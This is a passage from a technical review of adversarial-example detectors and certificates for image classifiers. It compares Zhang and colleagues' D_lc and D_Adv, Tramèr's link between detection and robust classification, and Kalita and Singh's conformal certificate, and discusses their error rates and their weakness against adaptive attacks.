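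D_lc and A²D are more similar than their descriptions suggest, since both attack the input and test how easily its label changes. D_lc's main advantage is that the defender specifies the attack budget, so the test can be less strict when the budget is small. A²D uses one setting for all budgets.

Since the false alarms come from clean images whose label an attack can change, adversarial training should reduce them. When Zhang and colleagues trained the VGG16 network on attacks of length 0.5, D_lc's false alarms fell from 29.9% to 7.6% at a budget of 0.1, and to 32.2% at a budget of 0.5. D_Adv flagged slightly fewer clean images but caught only 92% of PGD attacks at the smallest budget, compared with 99% for D_lc, perhaps because ten steps are less reliable at finding a label change on a network trained to resist attacks. Training on images with added Gaussian noise, which takes much less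 computation, also reduced D_lc's false alarms, to 51.5% at a budget of 0.5.

Both detectors are much slower than reading the logit gap. On one graphics card, D_Adv took 0.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 0.19 per ImageNet image, and D_lc took about twice as long. Both are still far faster than *randomized smoothing*, which classifies hundreds of noisy copies of the image to obtain a guarantee that holds with high probability. The version in these tests took 3.8 seconds per ImageNet image.

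### What the certified share measures

Besides the two error rates, Zhang and colleagues report the share of successful attacks that a detector both rejected and "certified". This share was between 64% and 80% for D_lc on ResNet-50, and between 62% and 83% for both detectors on VGG16.

For D_Adv, an attack counts as certified if the estimated constant $L'$ is at least

$$L^* = \frac{\text{gap}(x) + \text{gap}(x')}{\sqrt{2}\,\|x' - x\|},$$

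the smallest constant for which the inequality holds on this particular pair of images. They prove that D_Adv must then reject the attacked image.

Calculating $L^*$ requires the clean original $x$. Researchers have $x$ because they made the attack themselves. In deployment $x$ is unavailable, so the operator can't determine which of the detector's decisions are certified, or what share of them are.

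Suppose an attacked image has a gap of 3 and lies 0.5 from its original, which had a gap of 2. The required constant is $5/(\sqrt{2} \times 0.5) \approx 7.1$. If the detector's search changes the label and ends with a lead of −1, the estimate is $4/(\sqrt{2} \times 0.5) \approx 5.7$, which is too low for a certificate. If the search instead ends at −2.5, the estimate is 7.8 and the attack counts as certified. The detector rejects the image in both cases because the label has changed.

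When the attack uses its whole budget, the condition for D_Adv requires the search to end at least as far inside another class's region as the original was inside its own. This describes how thorough the search was on attacks the detector has already caught, and gives no protection against the next attack. The share of attacks that meet the condition also depends heavily on the type of attack and on how $L'$ is estimated. On VGG16 at a budget of 0.1, it was 76% for ordinary BIM attacks and 9% for attacks that aimed for a large gap, although D_Adv rejected every attack of both kinds. Taking the largest of several estimates of $L'$ raised the 9% to 98%.

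The word "guarantee" therefore applies only when the constant is known. The paper distinguishes these levels of protection, but at one point it reports a false alarm rate of 35% to 41% for the fully certified detector on SortNet at a budget of 0.5. Its table gives those rates for the two detectors with estimated constants and 58.5% for the certified detector.

### Attackers who aim for a large gap

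An attacker who knows about the inequality would try to end with the largest possible gap. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an attack that uses 100 optimisation steps to maximise the wrong class's lead within the budget. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.5, the attack changed 98.5% of the labels, compared with 78.5% for BIM, but both detectors caught every input whose label it changed. The attack did somewhat better on ImageNet.

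| Budget | Labels changed on ImageNet | Caught by D_Adv | Caught by D_lc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1% | 87.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.3 | 33.6% | 91.6% | 97.2% |
| 0.5 | 46.6% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| 1.0 | 70.3% | 98.8% | 99.6% |

At most 2.8% of the attempts got past both the classifier and D_Adv, and at most 0.9% got past both the classifier and D_lc. These figures are the success rate multiplied by the share missed.

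These are good results, but the attack probably wasn't very strong. At a budget of 0.5, it left more than half of the ImageNet labels unchanged. Tramèr gives an accuracy of 54% at that budget for an ImageNet classifier trained to resist attacks. An ordinary network should do far worse, so a better attack would probably have changed many more labels, and nobody knows how many of those changes the detectors would have caught.

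The attack also had the wrong target. Because the constant cancels, D_Adv doesn't compare the gap with any fixed limit. It checks whether ten gradient steps from the attacked image change its label. An informed attacker would therefore look for a wrongly labelled image whose label those steps don't change, for example one where the gradient points away from the nearest boundary. The search has no random starting point, so the attacker can reproduce it exactly and include it in the attack. A large gap makes the label harder to change, which may be why D_Adv missed more on ImageNet, but enlarging the gap is only an indirect way to defeat the search. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker can't bypass the certificate. This is true when $L$ is known, but it doesn't show that the search is secure.

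### What a detection claim implies about classification

Tramèr's theorem, described earlier with the noise test, turns any detector that withstands all attacks within $\varepsilon$ into a slow classifier that withstands all attacks within $\varepsilon/2$. He compares this to error-correcting codes. If a code can detect up to $a$ errors in a message, any two valid messages differ in more than $a$ places, so the receiver can correct up to $a/2$ errors by choosing the nearest valid message. The clean image corresponds to the valid message, and the attack's changes to the image correspond to the errors.

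The converse construction rejects any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$. If it accepts an attacked image with a wrong label, the classifier must give that same label to everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of the attacked image, including the point halfway to the original image. That point is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original, so the classifier was not robust to perturbations of that size.

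D_Adv approximates this construction, with ten gradient steps in place of an exhaustive search and a radius of $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon/2$. Doubling the radius protects more images but causes more false alarms. If the constant $L$ is known, the inequality can be used to work out exactly how much protection the larger radius adds. If $L = 1$ in Euclidean distance and $\varepsilon = 1.0$, the gaps of a clean image and a successful attack on it add up to at most 1.41. Suppose the detector rejects only gaps below half of that, 0.71. A clean image with a gap of 0.8 passes, and the detector catches any successful attack on it, because the attacked image has a gap of at most 0.61. The detector rejects a clean image with a gap of 0.2, but an attacker may be able to give that image a wrong label and a gap as large as 1.21, which passes.

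The lower limit thus protects every image that the system would have answered without an attack. In the SortNet test, a limit of 0.71 flagged 58.5% of clean images and a limit of 1.41 flagged 95%. Using the higher limit is worth flagging more clean images only if attackers can start from borderline images. That seems likely when they choose their own uploads, and less likely when they have to alter a given traffic sign.

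Results with mathematical proofs closely match the factor of two. Tramèr cites a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proven accuracy of 39% under attacks of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a detector with a proven accuracy of 37% at 8/255. At twice those attack sizes, the figures are 33% and 32%. He warns that the comparison means less for proofs than for experiments, because a slow enough computation can always prove more about an existing classifier. Still, adding the option to refuse an input seems to do little more than double the attack size a model can withstand at a similar accuracy.

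Experiments on detectors often claim more robustness than this relation makes plausible. Tramèr calculates that the results claimed for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 20/255, imply a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at half that budget, where the best classifier reached 59%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results on ImageNet imply at least 76%, compared with 30% for the best classifier. Either these results reflect a large, unrecognized advance in robust classification, or the attacks were too weak to expose the detectors' failures.

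The same calculation applies to D_lc. On the ordinary VGG16 network at a budget of 0.5, subtracting the 93.6% of clean images it flags leaves at most 6.4%, so the perfect detection rate implies almost nothing about robust classification. On the adversarially trained version, the calculation leaves at most 67.4% before subtracting the network's ordinary errors. This claim is easy to believe because the best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 66% under a change of 0.85, much larger than the 0.25 the theorem requires here.

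The vision transformer's result is more suspicious. At a budget of 1.0, the calculation gives 72.7% before accounting for ordinary errors, or roughly 53% if the network misclassifies a fifth of ImageNet images. That is about the same as the specially trained classifier's 54%, even though the transformer was not trained to resist attacks. The result is possible, but a stronger attack would probably lower it.

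### A certificate against mild changes

Kalita and Singh avoid the Lipschitz constant by measuring how far the logits move. By the bound from the first section, an image keeps its label if its gap exceeds $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$, where $\Delta$ is the change in its logits. They estimate from other images how large $\Delta$ is likely to be, because computing it directly would require running the network on the changed image, which already shows whether the label flips.

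The method is a form of *conformal prediction*, which turns measurements on a sample into a guarantee for the next case. The defender takes $n$ unlabelled images and applies to each one the six mild changes from the consistency score. For each image, the defender records

$$R = \sqrt{2}\,\max_k \|\Delta_k\|,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the movement of the logits under change $k$. The threshold is the $m$-th smallest of these values, with $m = (n+1)(1-\beta)$ rounded up and $\beta$ the error rate that the defender will tolerate. With 1,000 images and $\beta = 5\%$, it is the 951st smallest. A new image receives a certificate if its gap exceeds the threshold, which takes a single pass through the network.

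The certificate can fail only if the new image's $R$ is above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its $R$ is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top 50 is just under 5%, so the probability that an image receives a certificate and then flips is at most 5%.

Kalita and Singh tested this in 84 runs with convolutional networks and vision transformers on four datasets.

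| Tolerated error rate | Images certified | Certified images that flipped, as a share of all images | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | less than 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

No run exceeded the tolerated rate at any level. The margin is so wide because a failure requires the logits to move both unusually far and in a direction that lets another class overtake one with an unusually large lead.

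However, the guarantee limits flipped certified images as a share of all images, not just certified ones, which makes it weaker than it may sound. If a method certifies 23.2% of images, up to about a fifth of those could flip without breaking the 5% limit. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks certified only 1.2% of images on average. The rate would have stayed below 5% even if all of those had flipped, so the absence of violations there isn't evidence for the method. The observed rates are more informative than the guarantee, because fewer than one in a thousand certified images flipped at the 5% level.

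Coverage was much higher for transformers on STL-10, a set of somewhat larger photographs, where 63.5% of the images received a certificate. Accuracy was 98.9% on the certified images, compared with 82.6% on the rest. The method takes little compute and seems useful for picking out predictions that need no further checking, wherever it certifies enough images.

The guarantee covers only the six changes used in the calibration, at the same strengths, and it assumes that new images resemble the calibration images. The proof therefore doesn't apply when a threshold from clean data is used on corrupted images. In a test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such a threshold certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of the images, too few to be useful, although none of the certified predictions flipped.

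The certificate also provides no information about attacks, even very small ones. Raising the brightness by 10% changed the CIFAR-10 images by an average length of 19 at the network's input and flipped 2.8% of the predictions. In Zhang and colleagues' test on ImageNet, attacks that changed the input by a length of at most 1.0 flipped 70.3%. The datasets and networks differ, but the contrast is far too large for those differences to explain. An attacker chooses the direction in which the logits change fastest, and the six mild changes are almost never in that direction.

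The certificate is a poor filter against attacks because PGD tends to produce images with unusually large gaps. An attacked image with a gap of 25 could easily exceed the threshold and be certified with its wrong label, which might even stay the same under all six changes. The 5% limit and the high accuracy of certified predictions don't extend to attacked images, because those images don't come from the same source as the calibration images.
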